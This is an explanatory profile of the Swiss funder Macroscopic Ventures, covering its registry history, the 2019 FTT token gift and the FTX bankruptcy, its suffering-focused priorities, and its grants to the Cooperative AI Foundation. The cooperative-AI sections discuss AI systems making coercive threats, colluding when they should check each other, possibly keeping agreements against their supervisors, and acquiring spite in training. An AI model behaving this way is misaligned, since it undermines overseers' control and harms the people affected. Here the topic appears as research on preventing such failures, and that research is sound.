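# Macroscopic Ventures, formerly Polaris Ventures and the Center for Emerging Risk Research

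## What the organisation is and where its money came from

Macroscopic Ventures is a nonprofit in Basel, Switzerland, that gives grants and buys stakes in companies. Most of its work concerns artificial intelligence: how governments should regulate it, how AI systems and the people they act for can reach and keep agreements, and whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. It also funds work on animal welfare and on the long-term danger from fanatical ideologies and malevolent individuals. Most of its early wealth reportedly came from a single gift of cryptocurrency in 2019, which an employee of the exchange FTX made out of his salary.

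Macroscopic is a small organisation for the sums it handles. In a 2026 job notice, it described a team of 14 that would put up to $100 million into grants and investments that year. Idealist's *Macroscopic Ventures*, the organisation's profile on a charity jobs site, also has "up to" $100 million, but "annually" instead of "this year". Macroscopic Ventures' *Operations Manager*, a job notice from the year before, gave the 2025 allocation for grants and investments as $30 million. The EA Forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement whose followers try to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Its encyclopedia entry, *Macroscopic Ventures*, also gives about $30 million for 2025, but for grants alone. Both figures can be right only if Macroscopic invested almost nothing that year or exceeded its allocation.

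### Three names and one association

The organisation entered the commercial register of the canton of Basel-Stadt on 18 September 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR). On 1 July 2022 it amended its statutes and became Polaris Ventures (Polaris), a name unrelated to that of the Boston venture capital firm Polaris Partners. The Swiss Official Gazette of Commerce published the change on 1 September 2022, according to the register history at Moneyhouse, a Swiss company-information service.

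The second change of name, from Polaris to Macroscopic Ventures, happened sometime between late April 2024, when Moneyhouse's copy of the register still listed the association as Polaris, and 2025, when it was advertising jobs under the new name. Its registration number, CHE-455.562.321, is the same in the Center for Emerging Risk Research's *Transparency* (2021), a short statement about the organisation's legal standing, and in OnlineInfo.ch's *Macroscopic Ventures* (2026), a copy of the register from June 2026. The association that received the cryptocurrency in 2019 is therefore legally the same one that makes grants now.

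Macroscopic Ventures is an association (*Verein*) under Swiss law, though press accounts usually call it a foundation. The founder of a foundation irrevocably gives it assets for a fixed purpose, and a public authority supervises their use. The members of an association elect its board and can rewrite its statutes, including its purpose, without a state supervisor's approval. The commercial register lists the association's board and the people who may sign for it, but not its members, so outsiders cannot tell how many members there are or whether they include anyone outside the board.

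Macroscopic has used this freedom. In the April 2024 copy, its purpose is to improve the quality of life of future generations as comprehensively as possible, chiefly by supporting research on technological risks and putting solutions to them into practice. The fields it lists as most important are artificial intelligence, decision theory and game theory, research on how to set priorities, moral philosophy and population ethics (which deals with how many people should exist and how well off they should be), and the study of peace and conflict. By June 2026, the text at OnlineInfo.ch had one additional sentence, under which the association "can" also work to protect animals and reduce their suffering. This permits such work without requiring it, but it gives the animal welfare grants a basis in the statutes that they lacked two years earlier.

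According to the rest of its registered purpose, the association works in particular through scientific research and through raising and awarding funds, in Switzerland and abroad, and has no commercial interest or profit aim. The text doesn't mention buying shares in companies, although Macroscopic holds stakes in AI companies. The words "in particular" allow for other activities, and a nonprofit may invest its reserves.

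The legal form also explains why so little is known about the money. An outside auditor, Balfina Revision AG of Basel, has been on the register since October 2020, but Swiss law does not require an association to publish its accounts. A planned transparency register for legal persons may not change this. Neri-Castracane, Pfammatter and colleagues (2025) report in *Swiss foundation and association law* that the Swiss parliament agreed to exclude public-benefit foundations and associations, so Macroscopic will stay outside the new register if it counts as a public-benefit association. The 2026 job notice mentions "multi-jurisdiction charitable structures", which suggests that some of the money may now be held by sister bodies outside Switzerland, though the notice names none.

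### The board

In 2021 CERR named four board members: Ruairi Donnelly as president, David Althaus as vice president, Jonas Vollmer and Daniel Kestenholz. The same four appear in the register copy of June 2026, but that copy has to be read carefully because it lists old addresses next to new ones without dating either. As a result it has twelve lines for six people, including four for Kestenholz, one of them marked "resigned".

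A June 2023 gazette notice, which Moneyhouse reproduces, explains most of this. It records that Donnelly had moved from Berlin to New York, Althaus from Berlin to Gröbenzell in Bavaria, Vollmer from Berlin to Berkeley, and Kestenholz from the Swiss village of Schwanden to Amsterdam. The line marked "resigned" is the one for Schwanden, so the mark almost certainly means that the entry was superseded, not that Kestenholz left the board. No line shows that any of the four left. A copy that keeps old addresses might also keep former members, but the 2025 job notice is separate evidence for Kestenholz at least, since it lists him as chief operating officer.

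Vollmer also belongs to the association's executive management. Althaus and Tobias Baumann wrote a 2020 essay on reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors, a subject that has since become one of Macroscopic's fields of work. Donnelly is the donor whose salary paid for the tokens. Stefan Huber and Adrian Stefan Hutter, both of Zurich, may sign for the association but do not sit on its board. In June 2023 all six could sign only jointly, two at a time. The 2026 copy has one exception, an undated line that gives Kestenholz, at a Zurich address, sole signing power.

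### The tokens

Donnelly was one of the first employees of Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm with close ties to Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX. He became FTX's chief of staff when it opened in 2019 and helped to run CERR at the same time. Public information about the gift comes from a Wall Street Journal report of early 2023, which other outlets summarised. The fullest summary is the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Former FTX Executive’s Charity Generated Profits From Insider Token Prices*.

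FTX issued a digital token, FTT, for use on its exchange. Weeks before public trading began, it let early employees buy FTT at 5 cents. Donnelly asked for $562,000 of his salary in FTT, or 11.24 million tokens at that price. At his request, FTX sent them to CERR as a grant. Public trading then opened at $1, and CERR made millions of dollars by selling tokens in 2019 and 2020, while Donnelly still worked at the exchange. According to CryptoPotato, he resigned from FTX and Alameda later in 2020 to give more of his time to the charity. One of his colleagues also gave CERR $30,000 worth of FTT.

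The figures for the salary and the number of tokens come from Donnelly's lawyer. The charity's financial statements show that FTX sent the tokens as a grant. The Journal cited these statements, but they do not seem to be public. For the sales, the Journal relied on the statements and on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

At the opening price, the whole gift was worth $11.24 million, far less than the wealth that later reports attribute to the organisation. CryptoSlate's *Former FTX exec’s charity seeks to claw back $30M in funds* states that selling the tokens at $1 netted the charity $150 million, which is arithmetically impossible. CryptoPotato and Coinlive, summarising the same Journal report, give $150 million as the charity's total assets in early 2023, which makes sense.

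Four earlier figures remain in the edit history of the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry (2021). The first, for late 2020, comes from Stefan Torges's review of that year at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that has received grants from the organisation. The entry gives no source for the other three, though its references include CERR's own transparency page. The last column of the table shows the calculated price at which 11.24 million FTT alone would have been worth each sum.

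| Date | Reported sum | How the source describes it | Reported by | FTT price needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 | $45 million | Equity | EA Forum, from Torges | $4 |
| Late May 2021 | $350 million | Equity, mostly illiquid | EA Forum | $31 |
| September 2021 | $550 million | Equity, mostly illiquid | EA Forum | $49 |
| July 2022 | $200 million | Assets | EA Forum | $18 |
| Early 2023 | $150 million | Assets, about $30 million of them on FTX | CryptoPotato, from the Journal | $13 |

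CERR had already sold some tokens by the end of 2020, so the prices in the last column are too low for those it still held. Either FTT rose even further or a growing part of the wealth lay elsewhere, and probably both. The organisation invested some of its new capital in AI companies, including Anthropic. Digital Money Box's *Former FTX Executive Accused of Fueling a Charity Through Discounted FTT Purchase*, citing the Journal, still traces most of the organisation's wealth to the 2019 token transfer. There is no published breakdown of the total into tokens, other cryptocurrency and shares.

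CERR's equity rose twelvefold in under a year, then fell by about $350 million between September 2021 and July 2022. Grants cannot account for the fall, since the two large commitments known from 2021, $15 million for the Cooperative AI Foundation and $3 million for Carnegie Mellon University, come to about a twentieth of it. The swings roughly match cryptocurrency prices, which soared in 2021 and collapsed in the first half of 2022. "Mostly illiquid" would fit a very large holding of one exchange's token, which nobody can sell quickly without driving down the price, but it would fit shares in a private company equally well. The $550 million was therefore a valuation at the top of a market, and CERR could hardly have turned all of it into cash.

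### The dispute and the frozen account

FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. Polaris had about $30 million on the exchange, a fifth of its assets, and could no longer withdraw it. By early 2023 Donnelly was trying to sell the rights to the account for cents on the dollar. Buyers of such claims later collect whatever the bankrupt company pays out. CryptoSlate reported that Polaris had filed a motion to have the funds released, but none of the other summaries mentions a motion, and CryptoSlate's error over the $150 million is a reason not to rely on it here.

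The Journal's report cast the original gift in a poor light, and the headline of the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary includes the phrase "Insider Token Prices". The word "insider" can mislead because it usually suggests trading on information the public lacks, while the summaries describe a price that only staff could get and report no charge against Donnelly or the charity. The remaining complaint is that tokens that cost an employee 5 cents sold to the public for $1 or more within months, and that the president of the charity selling them was chief of staff at the company that had issued them.

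Donnelly's lawyer, Jason Halperin, replied that the tokens "were not FTX's funds". He argued that they were his client's unpaid wages, and that Donnelly had meant to give part of his income to charity since joining Alameda in 2017. This is a good argument that the tokens belonged to Donnelly. He gave up $562,000 of pay for an asset that could have become worthless, and start-ups commonly pay early staff in cheap shares on similar terms. But FTX still gave him the tokens at a discount. At the opening price they were worth twenty times the wages they replaced, and the charity's profit depended on that difference as much as on Donnelly's generosity.

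Ownership of the tokens mattered because the people who wind up a bankrupt company may sue to recover gifts it made before its collapse, which might otherwise have gone to its creditors. Polaris was a possible target if the tokens were a grant from FTX, as the charity's own statements apparently recorded them. But if they were wages, FTX had received work in return and the gift came from Donnelly. It also helped Polaris that the tokens had moved in 2019, because federal bankruptcy law reaches back only two years before the filing, in this case to November 2020. Suits can also be brought under state laws, though, and these often reach back four years.

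In December 2022 the FTX estate announced that it would arrange for the return of donations and take legal action against recipients who refused. A court-appointed examiner later found that FTX's lawyers had listed more than 1,200 charitable donations and started with the largest. In an EA Forum post on the examiner's findings, Molly, who follows the case with the lawyers of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote that the estate had collected about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without going to court. In May 2024 the estate sued a nonprofit in California and several related defendants, according to PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024). It filed about 25 more suits that November, as the two-year deadline for such claims ran out, according to The Block's *FTX sues exploiter who filed bankruptcy claim, Scaramucci, Storybook Brawl developers*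 (2024).

No suit against Polaris is publicly known. The deadline for filing one in the American bankruptcy court has passed, so a new suit there is unlikely unless Polaris agreed to extend it. A private settlement is possible and would have left little public record.

A later case shows that the estate still disputes the general principle that employees may direct their pay to charity. Ross Rheingans-Yoo, whom Bankman-Fried had recruited to help with FTX's charitable giving, wanted $650,000 of his bonus to go to the nonprofit 1Day Sooner. The trust that now recovers money for FTX's creditors opposed this. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-FTX Employee Can Give Bonus to Effective Altruism Group* (2026) reported that Judge Karen Owens found in January 2026 that the trust had no credible basis for its opposition. The trust gave notice of appeal within days, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Trust to Appeal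 Over Ex-Employee’s Donation of Bonus Pay* (2026). The ruling supports the idea behind Halperin's reply, but it concerns money that the estate still owed, not tokens that left FTX three years before it failed.

The outcome of the $30 million claim appears never to have become public. In October 2024, a judge approved FTX's plan for paying its creditors. If Polaris still held the account, it would have had a claim to payment under that plan. If Donnelly had found a buyer by then, the payment went to the buyer, and the charity received only the 2023 sale price.

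## The reasoning behind its priorities

Macroscopic Ventures bases its choice of causes on moral philosophy. In its 2025 notice for an operations manager, it asked applicants to share its values and named two, "suffering-focused ethics and longtermism". Suffering-focused ethics covers views on which preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. Longtermists hold that much of what matters morally lies in the far future, because most of the beings who will ever live may live then. Someone who accepts both will worry most about s-risks (suffering risks), which are risks of futures with suffering on a far larger scale than any so far.

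### The case for working on s-risks

David Althaus, now the association's vice president, argued for this priority three years before the association existed, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), which he wrote with Lukas Gloor. They argue that a civilisation that settles space could contain vastly more minds than have ever lived, so even a small share of terrible lives could exceed all the suffering in history. They imagine a future with 10³⁵ happy beings and an event that adds 10²⁵ unhappy ones, or one for every ten billion happy ones. Many people would be delighted with such a future, but Althaus and Gloor count the event as an s-risk because they define s-risks by the total amount of suffering, regardless of how much happiness exists beside it.

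Tobias Baumann reaches a similar premise without relying on space travel. According to Rozas's (2023) review of his book, *Avoiding the Worst*, the future will hold many more individuals than the present, if only because it will last so much longer. The book concentrates on s-risks that are "both realistic and avoidable", which adds the premises that such futures could happen and that people alive today can make them less likely.

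Althaus and Gloor argue that although most people would rather reduce suffering than cause it, good intentions have not been enough to prevent it in the past. Technology has made the treatment of farm animals worse, and evolution, which has no intentions, produced immense suffering among wild animals. They accept that happiness exceeds suffering, perhaps by a good deal, when averaged over all possible futures weighted by their likelihood. But most of that happiness comes from a few unlikely futures that contain vast amounts of it, so they are less confident that a middling future would be good. They also reject the ratio of happiness to suffering, a million to one, that some prominent effective altruists had given them in conversation.

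Althaus and Gloor argue that even if every particular s-risk scenario seems far-fetched, only one of many has to happen. Twenty independent scenarios with a 1% chance each, for example, give an 18% chance that at least one happens. This reasoning is sound, but the result depends on the individual probabilities, and nobody has good estimates of those. If each scenario had a one in 100,000 chance instead, the combined chance would be only about one in 5,000. Althaus and Gloor call the overall probability "significant", while the Center for Reducing Suffering, a research group that promotes work on s-risks, calls it "not negligible".

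The argument also depends on how much happiness it takes to outweigh a given amount of suffering, which Althaus and Gloor call an exchange rate. Suppose the future will contain ten units of happiness for each unit of suffering. Someone who thinks one unit of each cancels out should welcome that future and work to prevent extinction. But someone who thinks it takes a hundred units of happiness to outweigh one of suffering should expect the future to be bad on balance, and would do better to improve it than to make it more likely.

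The case still has some force for people who give suffering no special weight. Althaus and Gloor point out that people who are unsure which moral view is right should give some weight to suffering-focused ones, and that so few people work on s-risks that the first efforts may achieve a lot. But these arguments support only spending something on s-risks, which is a much weaker conclusion than putting them first. Althaus and Gloor also urge people who share their priority to cooperate with those who work to prevent extinction, partly because values differ and partly because both sides gain from compromise.

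The remaining premise is that someone can reduce the risk. Althaus and Gloor compare creating a utopia to hitting a bullseye, and argue that avoiding whole classes of terrible outcomes could be easier. It could, but only if people know which actions make those outcomes less likely. Althaus and Gloor concede that disaster shelters, for instance, might save humanity and still lead to a worse future if the survivors rebuilt with worse values. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, notes that measures against one risk may increase another. The best reply is to choose work that would be useful even if the s-risk argument were wrong, as is true of much of what Macroscopic supports, such as preventing wars and securing AI systems against theft.

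Neglectedness is a less reliable guide than the 2016 essay implies. In a later forum comment, Althaus admitted he had spent too much time on fringe subjects such as "lab universes", and warned about being drawn to worldviews that promise a lot of impact.

### Conflict between AI systems

In 2020 Jesse Clifton wrote a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Cooperation, conflict, and transformative artificial intelligence*. It takes a puzzle that political scientists have long studied in wars between states and applies it to AI. Fighting destroys things that both sides value, so there should be some peaceful settlement that both prefer, yet they sometimes fail to reach one.

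For example, suppose two AI systems contest a prize worth 100. Each would lose 20 by fighting, whoever wins, and each puts its own chance of winning at p. Each therefore expects to gain 100p − 20 from a fight and will refuse any offer below that. If p is 0.5, any split that gives both at least 30 will work. If p is 0.8, each requires at least 60, and the prize is too small to give both that much. The two minimums add up to 200p − 40, which is more than 100 when p is above 0.7, so no split can then satisfy both.

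Two estimates of 0.8 add up to more than 1, so at least one side is overconfident. Sharing information can correct this. If both learn that the first side would win 60% of the time, it needs at least 40 and its rival at least 20, which leaves plenty of room for a deal. But neither side can simply take the other's word for how strong it is, because each gains by seeming stronger than it is. They need a way to check each other's claims. AI systems may have one that states lack, if they can let a rival inspect their code.

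Other deals fail because one side cannot trust the other to keep them. Suppose both sides know that their chances in a fight are even, and an equal split has been proposed, but the first side could use its share to grow so strong that it would win 90% of the time. Its rival would then expect to lose 10 by fighting, and would have to surrender the whole prize if the first side demanded it. Foreseeing this, the rival prefers to fight now, for an expected gain of 30. If the first side could credibly commit to the equal split, the rival would accept it, because it would keep 50. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay that Althaus co-wrote, gives the example of Finland, which went to war with the Soviet Union in 1939 partly because it could not trust Moscow to stop at its first territorial demands.

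The calculation includes only the fighters' loss of 20. Other people's suffering doesn't count unless one of the fighters cares about it, and that concern may make things worse. Althaus and Gloor observe that a ruthless side can threaten to create suffering precisely because its opponent is compassionate. The s-risk is that someone carries out such a threat after bargaining fails.

This is the reasoning for cooperative AI, which Macroscopic has backed since 2021. One objection is that the same research could help AI systems coerce, because a tool that makes promises credible also makes threats credible. In the example with even chances, suppose the first side can bind itself to fight unless it gets 69. Its rival can accept 31 or fight for an expected 30, so it gives in. If both sides bind themselves like this, war is certain. AI systems that are good at keeping agreements with each other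 might also keep agreements to act against the people who supervise them.

The EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation* describes the foundation's aim as improving the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI "for the benefit of all humanity". Its supporters can reply that cooperative intelligence means building trust and calming disputes, and that a funder can choose projects on checking claims or detecting collusion rather than on making threats. This reply is good on intentions but weaker on consequences, because anyone can use published research, and a technique for making an AI system keep its word does not restrict what the system may promise.

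### Malevolent and fanatical people

In their 2020 essay on malevolent actors, Althaus and Baumann argued that dictators with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits helped cause some of history's worst catastrophes, and that advanced technology would let such people do far more damage. In a later post, Althaus extended the worry to fanatics, who may believe that making "wrongdoers" suffer is morally good and may count most of humanity as wrongdoers.

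Althaus's case for concentrating on such people rests on a distinction between intended suffering and suffering that is a side effect. People who love wild nature do not want animals to suffer, so they might accept a technology that removed the suffering and kept the nature, whereas someone who wants others to suffer will not accept a technology that prevents it. Althaus argues that as technology gives people more control over the world, accidental harms should shrink, and the future will depend more on what powerful people ultimately want.

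*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, on which the association's president, Ruairi Donnelly, gave comments, offers two kinds of evidence for this, one of them historical. Althaus and his co-authors judged that fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten deadliest episodes of intentional mass killing since 1800. The exceptions were the First World War and King Leopold's Congo. Leaving out famines and epidemics did not guarantee this result, because intentional killing need not be fanatical, as the two exceptions show. A greater weakness is that Althaus and his co-authors, who say they are not historians, decided for themselves which killings were fanatical.

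The other evidence is a survey of 3,082 adults in six countries. They were asked whether people should create hell, if it did not exist, to punish evil people with extreme suffering forever. Respondents counted only if they agreed, also chose "forever" in a separate question about the length of punishment, and thought that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. These made up 11–14% of the samples in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. After careless and inconsistent answers were removed, 1,084 people were left, or about 180 per country on average. Agreeing with a strange hypothetical in an online survey is also very different from acting on it. The results make it hard to claim that nobody holds such views, but they are poor evidence of how many people do.

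Fanaticism also makes the bargaining problem worse. Believers who think God or history is on their side overrate their chances, which raises p. They may treat a holy site or a doctrine as indivisible. Their enemies tend to believe their threats more readily than their promises.

These dangers would remain even if engineers learned to make AI do exactly what its owner wants, because the owner may be someone like Stalin. The concern with psychology therefore leads to computer chips, since a would-be tyrant needs either the chips to train a powerful AI system or a stolen copy of one. Compute governance would monitor and restrict access to advanced chips, much as controls on uranium slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Information security would make theft harder by protecting model weights, the numbers that encode a trained system. Neither helps against a tyrant who already runs an AI company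 or a government that has one, so Althaus and his co-authors also want safeguards against coups carried out with AI.

Two of Macroscopic's aims are in tension. Work on cooperation tries to build trust between rivals such as the United States and China, while export controls on chips deny China something it badly wants. The essay acknowledges that such controls can heighten tensions, but it also gives lifting them as an example of cooperation that might help fanatics gain power. Its model for combining cooperation with restrictions is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which ideological enemies worked together to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. That approach works when the danger is a third party, but it is much harder when each rival suspects the other of being the danger.

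### AI systems that may suffer

In the third route, suffering is an unintended consequence of pursuing some large-scale goal. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* calls s-risks of this kind "incidental". Althaus and Gloor imagine a powerful AI system that is indifferent to suffering and fills space with factories, worker robots and simulations. If some of these could suffer, or contained smaller programs that could, the system would still create them for the slightest advantage.

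This depends on whether software can suffer and whether software that suffers would be more useful than software that does not, and nobody knows either. Althaus and Gloor grant that the same process might also create happy minds by accident, but reply that the bad outcomes still matter more to anyone who gives at least some priority to suffering. They add that people value complicated and specific things, which an indifferent process is unlikely to produce by chance. The first reply again relies on giving suffering special weight. The second is more interesting, but it assumes that suffering is easier to produce by accident than a life worth living, and they offer little evidence for that.

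Still, the uncertainty is a reason to fund research on AI welfare. If a government or company ran large numbers of programs that suffered, doubts about whether they could suffer would give everyone else an excuse not to intervene. And if today's systems had interests that mattered, their treatment would be a moral problem now, regardless of what happens in the far future.

### How the stated aims have changed

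As the table shows, the organisation first described itself in terms of academic fields and later in terms of particular dangers. EA Forum contributors wrote the entries from that site, so those entries are weaker evidence of the organisation's aims than its own notices.

| Date | Stated aims, fields or values | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Quality of life of future generations; AI, decision theory, game theory, setting priorities, population ethics, peace and conflict studies | EA Forum, on CERR |
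| December 2023 | The same aim and fields | EA Forum, on Polaris |
| 2025 | Suffering-focused ethics and longtermism; a future guided by "reason and compassion for all" | Macroscopic Ventures |
| April 2026 | Existential risks from conflict; catastrophic misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical actors; AI welfare | EA Forum, on Macroscopic |
| 2026 | AI governance, policy and welfare; cooperative AI; societal long-term risks; animal welfare | Macroscopic |

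Macroscopic uses "societal long-term risks" to mean fanatical ideologies and malevolent actors. The change is smaller than it looks, because game theory and conflict studies are the disciplines behind cooperative AI, and the registered purpose still begins with the quality of life of future generations. But that older phrase would suit almost any longtermist charity, whereas the 2025 notice commits the organisation to a particular and disputed moral view. A general recruitment notice from June 2026 mentions a "value-aligned team" without naming the values. The omission may reflect a change of emphasis, or the advertisement may just be shorter.

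Macroscopic does not use the term s-risk in these notices, its Idealist profile or its registered purpose. Althaus uses it under his own name, and so does the Center on Long-Term Risk, which Macroscopic has funded. Calling Macroscopic an s-risk funder is therefore an inference from its people, grants and declared values. The inference is strong for most of its AI work but does not extend to animal welfare. Althaus defines an s-risk as involving vastly more suffering than Earth now contains, so the suffering on today's farms does not qualify. A funder with suffering-focused values has enough reason to help farm animals without a theory about the far future.

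## The grants: cooperative AI, suffering risks and AI welfare

Macroscopic's largest known grant is the $15 million that CERR committed in May 2021 to set up the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), a charity that funds research on how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people. The announcement accompanied a commentary in *Nature* on 4 May. On CAIF's 2021 website, CERR stated its usual aim of improving the quality of life of future generations and did not mention suffering or conflict.

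The same page named five future trustees: Allan Dafoe, now at Google DeepMind; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft; the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield; Dario Amodei; and Ruairi Donnelly. Donnelly was president of the funder, and Amodei runs Anthropic, in which the funder invested.

### What CAIF has received

CERR gave the $15 million in stages. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* (2023) records £1,948,409 as that year's share of a four-year commitment of £8.95 million from Polaris. The foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024) gives the next share as $3.0 million and the four-year commitment as $11.4 million. This is almost certainly the same commitment in another currency, since £8.95 million was worth about $11.4 million at the end of 2023.

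The Charity Commission's *Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION* shows £2.42 million in donations for 2022. It does not name the donor, who was very probably Polaris. The three years total £6.7 million, or about $8.4 million, a little over half of the original $15 million.

The accounts do not include the date the four years began. CAIF could expect about $3 million more in 2025 if they began in 2022, or about $6 million more over 2025 and 2026 if they began in 2023. Either way, the agreement expires by the end of 2026 and leaves $3.6 million of the $15 million unaccounted for. If the four years began in 2023, the 2022 donations would make up most of that sum. If they began in 2022, part of it may have paid for grants made in 2021, before CAIF became a registered charity.

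Polaris seems to have kept its promise after FTX collapsed in November 2022. At the end of 2022, CAIF had not yet received most of its income for that year, and the amount it was owed fell by about £2.2 million during 2023.

### Who runs CAIF now

Only two of the five founding trustees are still on the register. Amodei resigned on 1 March 2025. In May Hadfield succeeded Dafoe as chair, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, joined the board. Donnelly, Macroscopic's president, resigned on 6 June, and Jesse Clifton, a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic, became a trustee the same day. Clifton wrote the 2020 research agenda on conflict between AI systems. Thore Graepel of Google DeepMind joined in October.

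Open Charities, which copies the charity register, listed Hadfield, Dafoe, Graepel, Tang and Clifton in May 2026. CAIF's website also listed Horvitz, but that version still advertised a deadline of 16 November 2025. The register copy is newer, so Horvitz has probably left.

Macroscopic's seat on CAIF's board gives it some power over individual grants. A committee that includes outside advisers makes recommendations, and the trustees decide on every grant above £50,000. The threshold was £200,000 in the 2023 accounts. A Macroscopic employee now has one of the five votes on grants above £50,000, and most of the research grants that CAIF has published are larger than that.

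### What CAIF has paid for

CAIF made grants worth £1.8 million in 2023 and £1.0 million in 2024, mostly for university research. In one early grant, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology received $134,175 to run a contest at NeurIPS 2023, a large AI conference. The contest tested how well AI agents cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Entrants' agents played games from Melting Pot, a set of simulated worlds in which the players' interests partly conflict, so they have to coordinate, bargain and enforce agreements. According to CAIF's list of grants up to 2024, 117 teams made 672 submissions, but the list doesn't include their scores.

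CAIF organised a second contest in 2024, this time for agents built on language models, in text-based worlds that resemble tabletop role-playing games. It drew 878 submissions from 197 participants, and only 15 did better than the strongest baseline agent. This may be because cooperation in unfamiliar situations is hard to engineer, or because the baseline was good.

The CAIF grant closest to Macroscopic's worries about s-risks went to the Center on Long-Term Risk. CAIF's 2025 grant list shows £74,344 for a 2025–2026 project by Mia Taylor on how AI systems acquire goals about other agents. One such goal is spite, the wish that others do badly. A spiteful system would be especially dangerous in the bargaining problems described earlier, because it would gain something from carrying out a threat.

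Reinforcement learning rewards a system's behaviour, regardless of the goal behind it, so a model rewarded for winning a negotiation game might acquire the goal of getting a good deal or the goal of making its opponent lose. Taylor is testing whether a model that has seen more examples of behaviour consistent with a goal in earlier training is more likely to acquire that goal in later reinforcement learning. If so, developers could make spite less likely by changing the training data. The list dates from July 2025, when the project had barely begun, and gives no results.

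CAIF acknowledges on its website that research on cooperation can also help AI systems coerce. It therefore favours research that advances cooperation more than it advances deception or coercion, a policy it calls "differential progress". This policy is hard to apply without a way to measure coercive ability. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, has a grant of 639,830 Swedish kronor (roughly £50,000) to develop one.

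Other projects are further along. Wolfram Barfuss at the University of Bonn received €172,000 to study when learning agents start to cooperate without their designers intending it, and by December 2024 had a paper forthcoming in the journal *PNAS*. But the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (2025) acknowledged that many of the charity's projects were unfinished and that it was too early to judge their long-term effects.

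CAIF's researchers led its 2025 report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which sorts the ways groups of AI systems can fail. Systems with the same goals may fail to coordinate, and those with different goals may end up in conflict, as in the bargaining examples. Systems may also collude when people need them to compete or check each other. Developers who test one model at a time can miss all of these failures.

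Before publishing the report, CAIF presented a shorter draft to the people writing the European Union's code of practice for AI companies. CAIF says that the list of risks in later drafts of the code included most of the multi-agent risks it had proposed. This is its most concrete claim of influence on policy, though it does not show that the code has reduced those risks.

A lack of money does not seem to have held CAIF back. In 2024 it received just over 350 applications for research grants and funded three, for a total of £657,000. It ended the year with £2.7 million in reserves, 18 times the minimum it sets itself, all in cash that earned no interest. Either few people were proposing good work in such a young field, or CAIF had very high standards. It has since made its guidelines more specific, added a separate track for early-career researchers and started asking only the best applicants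 for a full proposal.

CAIF had more success with students. About 150 people applied for its first PhD fellowships in 2024, and it judged 30% of the applications relevant and high-quality. It offered places to 16 people, eight of them with full funding.

### New backers for CAIF

Macroscopic was practically CAIF's only donor until the end of 2024. The 2023 payment from Polaris equals CAIF's donation income for that year to the pound, and the $3.0 million from Macroscopic accounts for nearly all of CAIF's donations in 2024.

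That changed in 2026 with a research funding call of up to $10 million, more than all the donations CAIF received from 2022 to 2024. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* describes a partnership with a science philanthropy, an AI company and a British government research agency, with support from Google's charitable arm, Google.org. Researchers anywhere could apply by 9 August for grants of up to $300,000 or, in a higher tier, up to $1 million. The call covers the safety of large numbers of interacting AI agents that many different people and companies have built and deployed.

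The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* lists two papers from the partners among those that inspired the call. Google DeepMind's paper is about how very capable AI could emerge from a network of specialised systems instead of a single model. ARIA's paper proposes infrastructure that would let AI agents make secure contracts without an intermediary, which is one possible solution to the problem of trusting a rival to keep a deal.

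Macroscopic, CAIF's first funder, is not among the named partners, so CAIF no longer relies on it for all its research money. CAIF may still rely on Macroscopic for salaries and events, which a fund for outside researchers would not normally cover. The new money brings CAIF closer to a company whose products its research may need to criticise. Dafoe and Graepel, two of CAIF's five trustees, already work for Google DeepMind.

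### Grants to other organisations

In September 2021, CERR committed its other large early grant, $3 million to Carnegie Mellon University. According to EA Forum contributors, the money was to help establish the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab under the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. CAIF added $500,000 for 2021 to 2025. The lab works on the parts of decision theory and game theory that bear on whether advanced AI systems can cooperate, and runs workshops, online seminars and a visitor programme.

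Macroscopic supported work on AI welfare through New York University's Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program, which studies the minds and moral status of animals and AI systems. In a May 2024 EA Forum post, Sofia Fogel announced a $6 million endowment for the program. The forum's entry on Macroscopic lists the program as a past grantee but does not specify how much of the endowment came from Macroscopic. An endowment suits this subject because the returns can fund research for decades, and questions about machine consciousness are unlikely to be answered within the usual two- or three-year grant.

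The same entry lists, without amounts or dates, the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Institute for Law and AI, which researches how law can govern AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk has therefore received money from Macroscopic both directly and through CAIF.

Granted AI, a search service for grant applicants, lists three more recipients: Eleos AI, which studies AI welfare; Rethink Priorities, a research group with a long record of work on animals; and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. All three fit Macroscopic's stated aims. But these grants are reported but unconfirmed, because Granted AI gives no amounts or dates for them and its listing has a large error elsewhere.

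| Recipient | Amount | Date | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIF | $15 million committed | May 2021 | Founding and running a charity for cooperative AI | CAIF |
| Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, Carnegie Mellon | $3 million committed | September 2021 | Establishing the lab | EA Forum |
| Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program, New York University | Not stated | Not stated | Research on animal and AI minds | EA Forum |
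| Center on Long-Term Risk | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | EA Forum |
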